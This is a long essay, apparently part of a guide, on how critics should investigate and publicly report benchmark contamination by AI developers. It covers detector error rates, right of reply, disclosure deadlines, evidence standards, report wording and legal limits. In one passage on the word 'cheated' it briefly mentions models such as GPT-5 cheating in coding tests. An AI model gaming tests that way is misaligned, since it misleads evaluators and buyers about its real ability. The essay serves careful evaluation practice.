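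When a critic tests mostly Chinese models, it's hard to tell bias from convenience. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, so researchers can run any test they like on them, including those that need token probabilities. A critic with no bias against China could choose them for that reason. The effect on readers would be the same, so critics have good reason to publish the full list of models they tested and explain how they chose them.

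I think the most serious objection to naming, for readers as much as for developers, is that it penalises openness. Critics could find the GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data because the consortium had published it. Spiesberger and colleagues could find ZebraLogic in a dataset used for Olmo for the same reason. A closed developer that made either mistake would probably have escaped notice. *Gaperon* points out that outsiders have to take it on trust that closed developers follow the same standards. It adds that even published data is hard to verify, because few people can afford to repeat the training run and see whether it gives the same model.

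Closed developers don't make up for this by reporting their own checks. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Three of the 15 releases with downloadable weights reported some test for contamination, and none of the eight closed ones did. On a five-point scale of openness about training languages, multilingual tests and contamination, the releases with downloadable weights averaged 2.47 and the closed ones averaged 0.75.

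If critics name only the developers they can inspect, developers can best protect themselves by publishing less. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that developers used to disclose more about their data, but became more secretive to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability. A series of embarrassing stories about open models would give them another reason to disclose less.

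None of this justifies hiding contamination found by searching open data, because the score is wrong however the critic learned about it. But to keep readers from concluding that closed competitors are clean, the critic should say that the finding was possible only because the developer published its data, and should list those competitors as "could not be checked" instead of leaving them out. If the critic has also run a behavioural test on both open and closed developers' models, those results belong in a separate comparison, because a data search finds far more contamination than a behavioural test does. The critic can also ask the closed developers to search their own data in the same way, and can report which of them agreed.

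### Silence misleads people too

These objections all concern the harm that naming a developer does to it. Keeping quiet harms its competitors, and *Gaperon* gives an idea of how much. The paper's largest model averaged 65.9% on nine English and French tests when trained without the test sets. That put it below two other models with open training data, EuroLLM-22B at 75.6% and OLMo 2 32B at 79.3%. The version trained on the test sets averaged 81.1% and beat both. This was an extreme experiment, and the developers labelled the model clearly, so no competitor was harmed. But if a company had done this secretly and a critic had found out and kept quiet, two better models would have ranked below the company's model.

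A buyer who chose a writing model by its benchmark average would also have been worse off, because they would have picked the worse model. In tests with a smaller Gaperon model, a language model judge rated the contaminated versions' stories as somewhat less coherent and original than the clean version's.

Silence about a contaminated score can mislead buyers and push honest developers down the rankings, so a critic can't assume that it wrongs nobody. These harms justify telling people that the score is unreliable, which often requires naming the model but seldom requires saying anything about the developer's conduct. A buyer can avoid a bad purchase without knowing whether anyone meant to cheat. The justification also depends on the finding being true, since a false report would push an honest developer down the rankings too.

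### Fairness in choosing whom to test

A critic who plans to name developers should choose the models by a stated rule before testing them, such as the ten highest-scoring models on a given benchmark. The Gender Shades auditors chose companies by market share, influence and whether their products offered the functions the audit needed. Readers can dispute the choice only if they know the rule. A critic who already suspects a particular model can still test it, provided that comparable models get the same treatment.

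The same treatment doesn't guarantee the same error rate. Reddy M and Karmakar ran identical tests on six models, three from American companies and three from Chinese ones. In one test, they hid a wrong answer option from an MMLU question and asked the model to write it. In another, they hid a word of the question. Either test could flag a question, and between 66% and 77% of questions drew a flag for every model, which is no basis for singling anyone out. (The rates are also hard to interpret. Reddy M and Karmakar compare them with random guessing, but a language model can often fill in a missing word from the rest of the sentence.)

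They nevertheless describe DeepSeek-R1 as an anomaly with a "distributed memorization signature". It partly reconstructed the hidden option in 76.6% of cases, far more than any other model, but never reproduced an option or a word exactly. On a separate set of four-option questions, it got only 29.2% right, when guessing would give 25%. For one of the strongest models of its time, these results look more like a scoring fault than evidence of what it memorized. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers. If the scoring program counted this reasoning as part of the answer, exact matches would disappear, and partial matches would become more common because a longer text contains more of the right words. This is only a guess, but anyone planning to name DeepSeek would need to rule it out by reading some of the transcripts.

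Uppadhyay and colleagues found a similar problem with a detector called the Data Contamination Quiz, which shows a model a test question among slightly altered copies and asks it to pick the original. The prompt also names the benchmark. When the researchers changed only that name for the same 100 questions, the share of originals recognised changed by 1 percentage point for Aya Expanse 8B and by 23 points for Google's Gemma 3 12B. The choice of name could therefore make Google's model look much more or less contaminated than Aya. A critic comparing developers has to measure the false-positive rate separately for each model, and avoid naming anyone over a difference smaller than a change of benchmark name can produce.

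Choosing the detector after seeing the results is another way to choose whom to accuse. Earlier studies had flagged all seven models they tested on Flores, a translation benchmark. Uppadhyay and colleagues used STAMP, the test based on rewordings, and flagged only 1.2% of model-language pairs. The sets of models differed, and the two approaches measure different things, but a critic who had both could still accuse nearly everyone or nearly no one. If two detectors disagree, the critic should report both results.

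Even a fair comparison will rank some model first for suspected contamination. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), which audits three detectors on 25 models, describes its own evidence about closed industry models as comparative and not definitive. Ranking first among eight models is not a reason to name a model's developer unless the result would also be strong evidence on its own.

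Negative results need the same prominence as positive ones. *CleanScore* (2026) shows how to report them. It registered its plan in advance, tested five open models on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, and found no sign that any of them did better on the published wording than on a rewritten one. Two further preannounced runs had the same result. The paper also measured what the method could miss. Models fine-tuned on leaked questions gained 25 points on the original wording and 19 on paraphrases they had never seen, so comparing the two would miss about three quarters of the effect. A critic who reported only the negative result would therefore have given the five developers too much credit.

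### When the accuser has something to gain

A developer that accuses a rival of contamination has a conflict of interest, because it can gain customers from the rival's embarrassment whether or not the accusation is true. It may also have a stake in the benchmark. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's and Google's models for exposure to SWE-bench Verified, it was also judging a benchmark it had published in 2024.

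Data vendors that test for contamination have conflicts of interest. Scale AI, whose researchers wrote GSM1k, sells training data and runs private leaderboards, and evidence that public tests are unreliable makes private ones more attractive. A vendor may also be testing its own customers, and may even have sold one of them the contaminated data. Readers should know about these conflicts, but they are no reason to dismiss GSM1k, which had unusually good controls.

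The owner of a benchmark often has the best evidence of contamination, since it may be the only one who knows the canary string or has the held-back questions. But the owner of an established benchmark wants people to keep using it and may play down contamination. Someone launching a new benchmark benefits if people think the old one is contaminated. A statement can be more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when Cursor, which helped train Grok 4.5, admitted that the model had an unfair advantage on CursorBench.

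Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers discount the accuser's judgement, for instance about whether a transcript shows memory or a good guess, but it doesn't reveal which models the accuser left out or which tests it abandoned. A conflicted accuser should therefore fix the list of models in advance, include its own, and publish everything needed to repeat the test. The conflict then matters much less. If an independent group can recompute the ranking in a canary test, for example, a rival's result is as credible as anyone else's. If the evidence has to stay private, an independent group should examine it and decide whether to publish. A rival that can't arrange this should say only that the benchmark is compromised.

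### A rule for each claim

An accuser making an exposure claim should name the exact model and its developer if the evidence about that model alone meets the threshold for naming and the report covers every comparable model tested. Such a claim is narrow, buyers can use it, and the developer can check it against its own data. If the only evidence is a high ranking or a pooled test with no known error rate, the accuser should report the state of the benchmark without naming the developer.

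A claim that a score is inflated should name the model version that earned the score and give a range for the inflation. If the evidence is a gap in accuracy between old and new questions, the claim should report that gap for every model tested. It should not attach an assumed figure to a named model. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to MMLU accuracy, but they get this by multiplying reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, so it is not a measurement of any model. A good result on another test doesn't rule out inflation, because contamination can raise scores there too. Contaminated versions of an 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model gained up to 17 points on a medical test that was not in the leaked collection.

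Claiming that someone is responsible for contamination means naming them, so the claim has to rest on evidence about that organisation, such as an admission or its continued use of a score after a credible report of contamination. If nobody knows how the test questions got into the training data, the accuser can still name the model and say it was exposed to them, but should add that the questions may have come from a supplier.

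Accusing a developer of deliberate contamination requires checkable evidence of what particular people knew, not just the developer's reputation or a competitor's opinion. Without that evidence, the accuser should leave intent out of the report, including the headline. Withholding the developer's name doesn't make a weak claim of intent acceptable, because "a major lab is cheating" casts suspicion on every major lab.

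## Contacting the developer before publication

A critic who has decided to name a developer should give it a right of reply, meaning a chance to answer the finding before publication. This is fair, and it also makes the report more accurate, because the developer can search its training data and the critic usually can't. The developer may confirm the finding or show that the critic tested the wrong version of the model.

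Developers sometimes disclose more when asked. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 30 developers' flagship models on whether the public could learn how much each model's training data overlapped with its tests. They invited every developer that scored zero to rebut the score or add information, and obtained new information on three models. Wan and colleagues report that, for the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. These were requests for openness, though, and a developer facing an accusation may well say less.

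### What to send

The message should let a competent engineer repeat the test without having to ask for anything else. It should include:

- the exact model version, how the critic got access to it, and the dates of the tests
- the test items behind the claim, with the flagged ones marked
- the prompts, settings, code and threshold
- the raw results, including those for known negatives and other models, and any tests that found nothing
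- the draft sentences that name the developer, and the headline
- the critic's questions, the deadline, and what will happen if nobody answers

The draft wording matters because a developer that sees only the word "contaminated" may deny cheating when the critic claims only that the model was exposed to test items.

Unpublished test questions are an exception to sending the developer everything, because they could end up in its next training set. The critic can send a sample and offer the rest if the developer promises in writing not to train on them.

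The most useful questions are factual ones that only the developer can answer. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) gives an example from AfriXNLI, a language-understanding test whose development questions come from an older benchmark, XNLI. Two of the three models it tested were documented as trained on XNLI's development data, and both did much better on those questions than on the test questions. One of them, mDeBERTa, got 100% of the English development questions right but only 89% of the test questions. The third model, XLM-R-large, got 99.8% and 100%, which suggests that it was trained on the test questions too. Its documentation doesn't specify the splits, so the paper presents this "as a consistency rather than a fact". Whoever trained the model could probably settle this by stating which splits they used.

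In most cases the critic should also ask which training stages used the items, which base models, teacher models and outside datasets the developer relied on, and when it first learned of the problem. If a company built its product on another developer's base model, the critic should contact both. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI, notes that coordination is especially hard when one flaw affects several systems.

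### How security researchers give notice

People who find security flaws in software have argued about giving notice for some 30 years. They usually follow coordinated disclosure, telling the software's maker first and giving it time to fix the flaw before they publish. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* comes from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes such reports on to the companies affected. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* covers a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company's AI finds in other people's software, and its new deadlines apply to reports from January 2027.

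| Policy | Normal wait | If attackers are already using the flaw | If the maker doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Likely shorter | Sends a reminder, then publishes |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, or 30 days after a fix | 7 days | Publishes at the deadline |
| Anthropic | 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, or until a fix if sooner | 7 days | Tells an outside coordinator after 15 days, publishes at the deadline |

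Several features of software vulnerability disclosure carry over well to contamination. Whoever finds the flaw sets the deadline at the start, and the company can't veto publication. Google Project Zero (2019) states the deadline in its first report to the company, so nobody can mistake it for a threat made later. CERT/CC promises not to surprise companies with an announcement, and it publishes a company's statement even when the company disagrees with its assessment.

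A contamination finding justifies a shorter wait than a security flaw does. Security researchers delay publication because publishing early would help attackers before users have a fix. A contamination finding can't be used in an attack, and a developer can answer questions about its training data without first repairing the model. While researchers wait, buyers keep relying on a doubtful score. The wait therefore only needs to be long enough for the developer to check the finding and reply.

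Proposals for reporting AI flaws mostly follow the practice for software security flaws. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes that people report security flaws to the model's provider first, through a confidential channel, and that the provider be mainly responsible for assessing them. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) extends the idea to any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Contamination doesn't fit that definition neatly, because a contaminated model may behave just as its developer intended and the fault may lie only in the published score. It would also be odd to let a developer decide whether a complaint about its own score deserves attention.

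### Journalists, Data Colada and statcheck

Journalists' codes set no fixed number of days for a reply. Under the broadcasting code of Ofcom, the UK regulator, programmes that allege wrongdoing should give those concerned an appropriate and timely opportunity to respond. A reporter usually sends a list of the allegations and prints the gist of the answers. A critic of an AI developer should likewise seek and report a response to each claim separately, since a company may admit that its model was exposed to test data but deny that anyone intended it.

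Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists who check published research, has a policy of sending a draft to the authors whose work it discusses and asking what it should change before posting. This suits technical disputes, in which the person criticised often knows of a detail that changes the result.

In one case of suspected fraud, the bloggers instead took their evidence to Harvard, the researcher's employer, in 2021 and published in June 2023, after the university had investigated. The researcher still sued them. Harvard could demand records that the bloggers couldn't. An AI company has no such institution above it, so a critic who suspects deliberate contamination would need an outside auditor or a regulator to investigate.

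In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral researcher at Tilburg University, ran a program called statcheck on about 50,000 psychology papers and posted the results on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, without first notifying the authors. Statcheck recalculates the p-values in a paper and flags any that don't match the reported statistics. Many authors learned of the check from an automatic email about a comment on their paper, even if the program had found no errors in it. The German Psychological Society complained that false alarms could damage researchers' reputations and that mistaken comments were hard to get removed.

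One can reasonably defend the postings because the program only compared numbers the authors had published themselves, so any reader could check a flag in a few minutes. Nobody outside the company can check a detector's result on a closed model that easily. Someone who ran a detector with a 5% false-positive rate per model on 1,000 clean models, and automatically posted every result, would make about 50 false accusations.

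Two rules in Anthropic's policy would prevent most of this. A human researcher generally reviews and confirms each finding before the company sends it, and the company tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. Anyone who scans many models for contamination should adopt both rules.

### How long to wait

Two weeks is a reasonable default deadline for a developer's first answer. The Soofi S consortium took only a week after the public criticism to confirm that GPQA questions had leaked, but it had documented its data unusually well. If a developer says what it is searching and when it will finish, the critic can extend the deadline to perhaps 45 days. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation to deal with a software flaw, but that usually takes more work than searching for a few hundred questions. A small university group may still need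 the extra time more than a large company does. If nobody has replied after a week, the critic should send a reminder to a second address, because the first message may have gone to the wrong inbox.

Notice can be much shorter when the evidence is already public. If the test questions are in a dataset that anyone can download, other people can check the claim within hours. The critic should still write to the developer, but can publish a day or two later, or the same day if others are already discussing the finding. Longer notice is needed if only the model is public and the evidence is a statistical test, because the developer may know of a reason the result is wrong.

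Someone may also be about to make a decision based on the score, such as a hospital choosing a model at the end of the week. This is the closest thing to a security flaw that attackers are already using. The critic can give the developer two days' notice, or privately tell the hospital that the score is in doubt and publish the report later. The critic can also publish a warning about the benchmark that names no developer, which requires no notice. Urgency doesn't strengthen the evidence, so the critic should shorten the notice only for a claim that already meets the threshold for naming. A claim about intent is almost never urgent, since buyers don't need it.

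### Why a bare denial is weak

Innocent and guilty developers both have reason to deny an accusation, so a denial is weak evidence of innocence. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of developers with clean models and 80% of those with contaminated models would issue a flat denial. A denial would then lower a 75% probability of contamination only to about 72%. If 60% of developers with clean models could produce a documented search of their data that found nothing, but only 10% of those with contaminated models could, such a search would lower the probability from 75% to 33%.

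A developer can also sincerely deny contamination and be wrong. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on CodeForces programming problems and claimed there was no contamination. An outsider later found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, and the newer ones may have been harder, but OpenAI's denial gave readers no way to tell whether contamination explained the difference. OpenAI also denied accusations that its o3 model had cheated on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark. Zhang and colleagues cite that dispute as an example of a charge that is hard to verify and so erodes trust.

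A developer's failure to reply is weak evidence of contamination. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a transparency report, but only 30% did in 2025. A full report takes far more work than answering one question, but many companies evidently ignore researchers for reasons unrelated to guilt. The critic should report that the developer did not reply, give the dates of the messages, and draw no conclusion from the silence.

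### What could clear the developer or confirm the finding

Searching the training data is the most direct way to check a claim that it contained test data, and can confirm a finding beyond reasonable doubt. For *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), researchers searched T4, an open training corpus of tables, for the unusual column names of a test dataset about women's employment. They found all 753 test rows with their answers. Some column names differed between the two sources (`k618` and `kids618`), so a search for exact copies of whole records could have missed these rows.

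A developer can almost never prove that a test is absent from its training data. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a small model whose developers used a 13-token filter much like the one Alibaba used for Qwen2.5-Math. The final check removed 23 examples, and the paper calls this "not a proof of zero contamination". Zhang and colleagues write that developers train in several stages on different datasets and may not keep good internal records of them all.

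An overlap search can also make a developer look worse than it is. When Zhang and colleagues compared The Pile, a public training corpus, with various tests, some of the matches were only stock phrases, such as "where B is the area of the base and h is the height", which appears in MATH but is also standard wording in geometry textbooks. The developer should therefore publish examples of the matches along with the percentage, and describe which data it searched and what counted as a match. A critic can fairly ask for this information, but not for proof that the training data contained no test material.

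If the accusation is that contamination inflated a score, the developer can remove the test items it found in its training data and recalculate the score on the rest. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a compact model, reports this comparison for its main benchmarks. On most of them, the scores on the original and cleaned tests differed by no more than 2.5 points, and a few scores rose slightly after cleaning. The paper concludes that contamination had limited impact. This is useful evidence, but if the search missed test items that appear in the training data in paraphrased form, those items remain in the "clean" set and still raise its score.

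Results on new items of matched difficulty, written by someone else, avoid that weakness. They can rebut the claim that a model's score is inflated but not the claim that the model was exposed to the test items, as the Llemma models' results on GSM1k showed.

If a developer can't publish its data, it can let an outside auditor search it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses possible terms for evaluators working inside AI companies. The evaluators would share their full findings with the developer before publication, as the evaluation group METR did in pilot assessments. The developer could remove security-sensitive or commercially sensitive details, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. The paper also considers disclosing only that a review took place, for what purpose and when. Such a review can't clear an accused developer, because outsiders don't learn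 what the evaluators found. A review also can't clear the developer if the developer can block publication, so the two sides should agree on what they will publish before the search begins.

A developer's best answer to a critic may be one it publishes before anyone asks. Cursor's footnote about the snapshot of its codebase, in the July 2026 post that launched Grok 4.5, contains most of what a good reply would: what got into the training data, which benchmark it affected and in which direction, and what the company had done about it. Cursor also admits that the size of the effect is unclear, which is more believable than an assurance that it was small. It doesn't explain how it discovered the mistake or how many CursorBench tasks the snapshot covered. It could narrow down the effect by comparing the model's scores on tasks from before and after the snapshot. The post excludes the CursorBench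 score, but a chart caption on Cursor's product page lists CursorBench among the benchmarks. A critic who receives a correction should ask the developer to make it everywhere the score appears.

### How many developers publish overlap figures

Many of these disputes would be short if developers published overlap figures along with their scores, but few do. Zhang and colleagues checked 30 models with results released before September 2024, and nine passed. Four passed because anyone could search their training data, and five because they came with published overlap figures or an account of how the developer had filtered out test items. Those five included GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.

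Later counts are lower because the criteria are stricter. Wan and colleagues found that none of 13 companies disclosed enough in 2025. In the latest count, *What Carries Forward?* (October 2026), Islam and Zaman examined the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families and found that none met the same index's full requirement on overlap. They looked only at pre-training and gave no credit for checking selected benchmarks, so they say this result doesn't contradict the evidence that some developers publish useful figures. Their sample also contains no closed models.

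In their paper's 24 comparisons of successive releases in the same family, developers disclosed less about the later release in 11 cases and more in only six. A company accused over a new model may point to the careful filtering it described for the previous one. That answers the accusation only if the company confirms that it used the same procedure again.

The EU's rule on public summaries of training content and California's training-data law, AB 2013, do not yet require developers to publish how much their training data overlaps with the tests whose results they report.

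### Whether notice lets a developer bury the finding

Some critics will object that a warning gives a guilty developer two weeks to destroy the evidence. The developer could take down a dataset, change a model's documentation, or train the model to stop reciting test questions. If the model is closed, the developer could retrain it this way without telling anyone, and the critic's test would no longer work.

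A critic can prevent most loss of evidence by collecting it before writing to the developer. That means downloading the model's weights if they are public, archiving the datasets and documentation, and keeping dated logs of every query. For a closed model, a second person should also repeat the test independently before that message is sent, so that the finding doesn't rest on one person's transcripts. If the developer then changes the model, both people still have their records, and a sudden change just after the message would itself be worth reporting.

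The critic can also prove when the report existed by posting its hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file is altered even slightly. Releasing the report later lets others check that it hasn't changed since the hash was posted. In an online discussion of Project Zero's rules, *Policy and Disclosure*, one commenter describes this as a classic habit of security researchers, who also name the product, but a critic of an AI developer should leave the name out.

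Project Zero itself now publishes names early. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team reveals, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which company received the report, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires, while keeping the details secret. This puts pressure on the company from the first week, as the objection asks. But Willis justifies the trial partly by saying that the mere existence of flaws in software is "neither surprising nor alarming". A notice that a company had received a contamination report, by contrast, would already be an accusation. It would alarm the company's customers, and the company would have no published evidence to rebut.

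A developer may also publish its own account before the critic's report appears. If that account is honest and withdraws the score, readers have what they need, and the critic has lost only the chance to publish first. But the critic shouldn't have to wait out the rest of the two weeks if the account is misleading. The critic should therefore state in the first message that the wait ends as soon as the developer comments publicly on the finding.

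## Writing the public report, its legal limits and its correction

The critic can publish once the developer has answered or the deadline has passed. Most people who hear about the finding will see only a headline or a single sentence, so each has to be accurate on its own.

### Matching the sentence to the evidence

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* records each benchmark result with the dataset version and test conditions, and where a paper omits these, it keeps only a narrower claim. This rule would also suit an accuser. The table applies it to contamination, using invented details about an imaginary Model X.

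| What the critic has | A sentence this supports | A sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Test items in the published training data | "The training data for Model X 2.1 contains 140 of the benchmark's 500 test questions." | "Model X's score is 28% too high." |
| A random canary that ranks first among a million strings | "Model X 2.1 trained on text containing the canary. A model that had not would rank it first at most once in a million times." | "The chance that the company is innocent is one in a million." |
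| Long, distinctive items recited from short prompts | "Model X 2.1 reproduces these 12 items word for word, so it probably trained on them or on close variants." | "Model X cheated." |
| A lower score on new questions of matched difficulty | "Model X 2.1 scored 9 points lower on the new questions, give or take 4." | "Contamination added 9 points." |
| A pooled test with no known error rate | "Some models may have trained on this benchmark, so treat its scores with caution." | "Model X is contaminated." |
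| A test that found nothing | "We did not detect contamination, but we would probably have missed it if the model saw fewer than 100 of the 500 items." | "Model X is clean." |
| Dated proof that the company knew of the problem | "The company received our report on 3 May and was still advertising the score on 1 June." | "The company trained on the test deliberately." |
| An internal instruction that the critic has authenticated | "On 9 January a manager told the team to add the test set to the training data." | "All of the company's scores are fake." |

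Softening the verb doesn't make an unsupported claim acceptable. "The company may have cheated" still raises the question of intent, and 12 recited items are no evidence about intent either way. "Consistent with contamination" is also a poor phrase, because even a very weak result can be described that way, and many readers will take it to mean that contamination occurred.

Readers also can't tell from the word "cheated" whether a company or its model did it. Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, uses the word both for something AI companies ignore in order to report good scores and for the behaviour of models such as GPT-5 in coding tests. Someone who shortens such a post into a headline could easily present a model's behaviour as a company's misconduct.

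### What the report must contain

The critic has already sent the developer most of the technical material. The public version should contain:

- the exact model version and the dates of the tests, since a developer can change a closed model without changing its name
- the kind of access, including whether the model could search the web (if it could, it may have looked up the answers during the test, which is a different fault from training on them)
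- every test the critic ran, including the abandoned ones
- the false-positive rate on known negatives, with the number of items and models behind it
- the other explanations the critic considered, and which of them the evidence doesn't rule out
- the developer's answer to each claim, or the dates of the unanswered messages
- the critic's conflicts of interest
- the prompts, settings, code and raw outputs, so that others can repeat the test
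- a plain sentence on which of the four claims the critic is not making

Critics are most tempted to shorten the report's list of other explanations. For example, a model may look contaminated because it does worse on questions written after its training cut-off, but Angulo and colleagues cite research in which reformatting the questions alone could create or remove that drop. A critic who has tried only one format should mention that formatting could explain the result.

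Publishing the data for replication can spread the benchmark. If a report prints 50 test questions with their answers, the next web crawl may collect them. The critic can put the items in an encrypted archive and give the password in the report, which keeps out crawlers while still letting people read the items.

Testing a closed model can leak questions as well, because each prompt goes to the company that runs the model. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers who tested closed models through web interfaces exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. If a later version reproduces more of a benchmark than the earlier one, the critic's prompts may have contributed. The report should therefore state whether the service's terms allowed the company to train on those prompts.

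### The CONDA database

A critic can also file a finding in a shared register. The best known is the Data Contamination Database from the 2024 CONDA workshop on data contamination. Anyone can propose an entry through a pull request, which others can discuss before the maintainers accept it. According to Sainz and colleagues, contributors name the model or training corpus, the benchmark, and the percentage of each split they believe leaked. They also record whether the evidence comes from the data or from the model's behaviour, and supply that evidence or a paper containing it.

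In its 2024 call for submissions, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) also welcomed evidence that a model or corpus was not contaminated, and contributors filed 144 such entries. This is a strength, since researchers rarely publish such results on their own. The public discussion of each entry is another strength, because readers can see who objected and why.

The database has serious weaknesses as a record of accusations, though. It counts anything above 0% as contamination. It therefore lists the Llemma models as contaminated with GSM8K, although the GSM1k comparison showed no real gap in their scores. It also lists Mistral-7B as contaminated with ARC-Easy. That entry probably rests on the borderline result of Oren and colleagues' item-order test, but the summary table omits their caution.

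Readers who take the chart of entries for a ranking of offenders will also think worst of some of the more candid companies. GPT-3 has 24 entries for test sets, Google's GLaM has 17 and GPT-4 has 16, while Claude 3 Opus has one. The developers of the first three had searched their own training data for test items and published what they found. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a pass in their study of train-test overlap.

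Sainz and colleagues warn that the entries are "hardly comparable" because the evidence comes from such different methods, and they urge users to check how each entry came about. They report 566 entries, but the 432 positive and 144 negative ones add up to 576, so at least one of these figures needs correcting.

The call for submissions includes no request that contributors contact the developer. A register that names companies should have a field for the developer's answer. It should also record the model version, the type of claim (exposure or inflation), the detector's false-positive rate and the entry's current status, such as confirmed, disputed or withdrawn.

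Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* avoids much of this difficulty by inviting people to submit benchmarks instead of accusations. It searches large collections of web text for the test items and lists the share found in each collection. For the reading test SQuAD, the share ranges from 1.5% to 40.1%. The table doesn't name developers, so a mistake in it doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

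### A disclosure form that stays with the score

Angulo and colleagues' August 2026 paper proposes a form that whoever publishes a benchmark score fills in and attaches to it. It has four fields. Three of them cover results for subgroups of questions, the effort that went into getting good answers out of the model, and whether anyone can generate fresh questions of the same kind. The remaining field concerns contamination, which Angulo and colleagues define more broadly than the presence of test items in the training data. It has a separate entry for each of five ways in which an answer can reach a model:

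- The test item itself was in the training data.
- The documents from which someone wrote the item were in the training data.
- The item asks about an event whose outcome was known before training ended.
- The item is new, but follows a pattern the model has practised heavily.
- The model found the answer during the test.

For each entry, the reporter writes "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "n/a". The reporter should explain an "unknown": nobody in their position could know, nobody checked, or they know but won't say. The reason is useful in a dispute because an outsider who can't see the training data and a developer that has never searched it would both write "unknown", but only the developer could check. A critic can ask the developer to fill in the form and then publish the answers, including any marked as withheld.

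For example, one paper on a clinical genomics test reports controlling direct exposure by withholding the answers to the scored questions and planting a canary. It also acknowledges not controlling exposure to the underlying case reports, which are public. Readers learn more from that admission than from a general assurance that the test is clean.

The form is limited as evidence because developers fill it in themselves and nobody outside can verify the entries. A company could write "controlled" based on a filter that misses paraphrases. The form also has no place for an outsider's finding or the developer's reply to one. It can't replace a critic's report, but a developer that has confirmed a problem could use it to mark the affected score.

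Angulo and colleagues also tested whether outsiders could apply the scheme to existing documents. Two coders rated the first benchmark score in each of 38 documents, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements. Only 5% of the documents fully reported a control for direct exposure. None of the 12 system cards, the long reports that developers publish with new models, mentioned one for that score. The coders' ratings for direct exposure matched in 69% of the 29 documents in the main round, so applying the scheme still takes a good deal of judgement.

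### Rewriting a headline from March 2025

In March 2025, Greene reported in *AI benchmarking scandal*, an article for the technology site The Stack, that people could get several well-known models to output the test sets of MMLU and GSM8K. The headline was a question about whether top models had been "caught gaming the system". According to the article, the analysts behind the evidence interpreted it as contamination at a minimum and, at worst, widespread deceit by AI companies.

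A second outlet, Computing, covered the story under the headline *Leading AI models accused of cheating benchmark tests*. The worst case was now in the headline, presented as an accusation instead of a question.

The evidence came from Louis Hunt, a former chief financial officer of the AI company LiquidAI, who had released documents about five models: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium, Meta's Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. To his credit, Hunt had also released code for repeating the test. But Computing didn't report how many questions each model reproduced, how much of each question the prompts included, or how the models responded to questions that couldn't have been in their training data. It printed no reply from any of the companies.

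The main support for the claim of intent was a remark by Yoan Sallami, head of the software company SynaLinks, that it was "impossible for them to not know". Sallami was inferring this from outside. A developer can be unaware of contamination, as the Olmo team was when it published ZebraLogic scores without realising that half of the test was in its training data.

Computing also listed OpenAI among the accused, but its evidence was different. A Berkeley researcher had tested OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and measured a score of 30%, while OpenAI had reported about 50%. OpenAI's choice of testing software, which the researcher questioned, may explain the difference. The article gives no example of an OpenAI model reproducing a test set from memory.

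A version that keeps to the evidence might read:

> Five AI models can recite questions from public tests, analyst reports
>
> Louis Hunt, a former finance chief of the AI company LiquidAI, has published outputs in which models from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI reproduce benchmark questions word for word. Hunt has also released code so that others can check. The outputs suggest that the models trained on copies of the questions, which are easy to find online. They do not show how much this raised the models' scores or whether anyone at the companies knew. [Number of questions for each model; length of the prompts; results on newer questions; each company's answer.]

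A reporter would have to fill in the brackets before publishing. Without that information, the story should be about the benchmarks, under a headline such as "Questions from popular AI tests may have leaked into training data". The o1 result belongs in a separate article about two different scores for the same model.

Writers also overstate what score gaps show. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, a 2024 newsletter item, reports that several named models did better on GSM8K than on similar new problems, and continues, "Apparently the models had seen GSM8K's test set". The evidence supports a weaker claim, such as "exposure to the test is one possible reason for the gap".

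### What US law protects

In US law, defamation is roughly a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Opinions are usually protected. According to the ACLU's case summary, *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), that protection applies as long as speakers share the facts that led to their opinion. Labelling an accusation as an opinion isn't enough. The Supreme Court's example is that "in my opinion John Jones is a liar" is no different from a flat statement that he is one. Similarly, adding "we believe" to "the company cheated" would give little protection.

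Two appeals courts have dealt with scientific claims about a company's product. The Second Circuit decided one of the cases, *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.*, in 2013. ONY and Chiesi sold rival lung treatments for premature babies. Chiesi paid for a study, and doctors who had consulted for Chiesi reported in a peer-reviewed journal that babies given ONY's product were 49.6% more likely to die than those given Chiesi's. ONY argued that the doctors had deliberately left out data on length of hospital stay, which would have shown that the babies given Chiesi's product were healthier to begin with.

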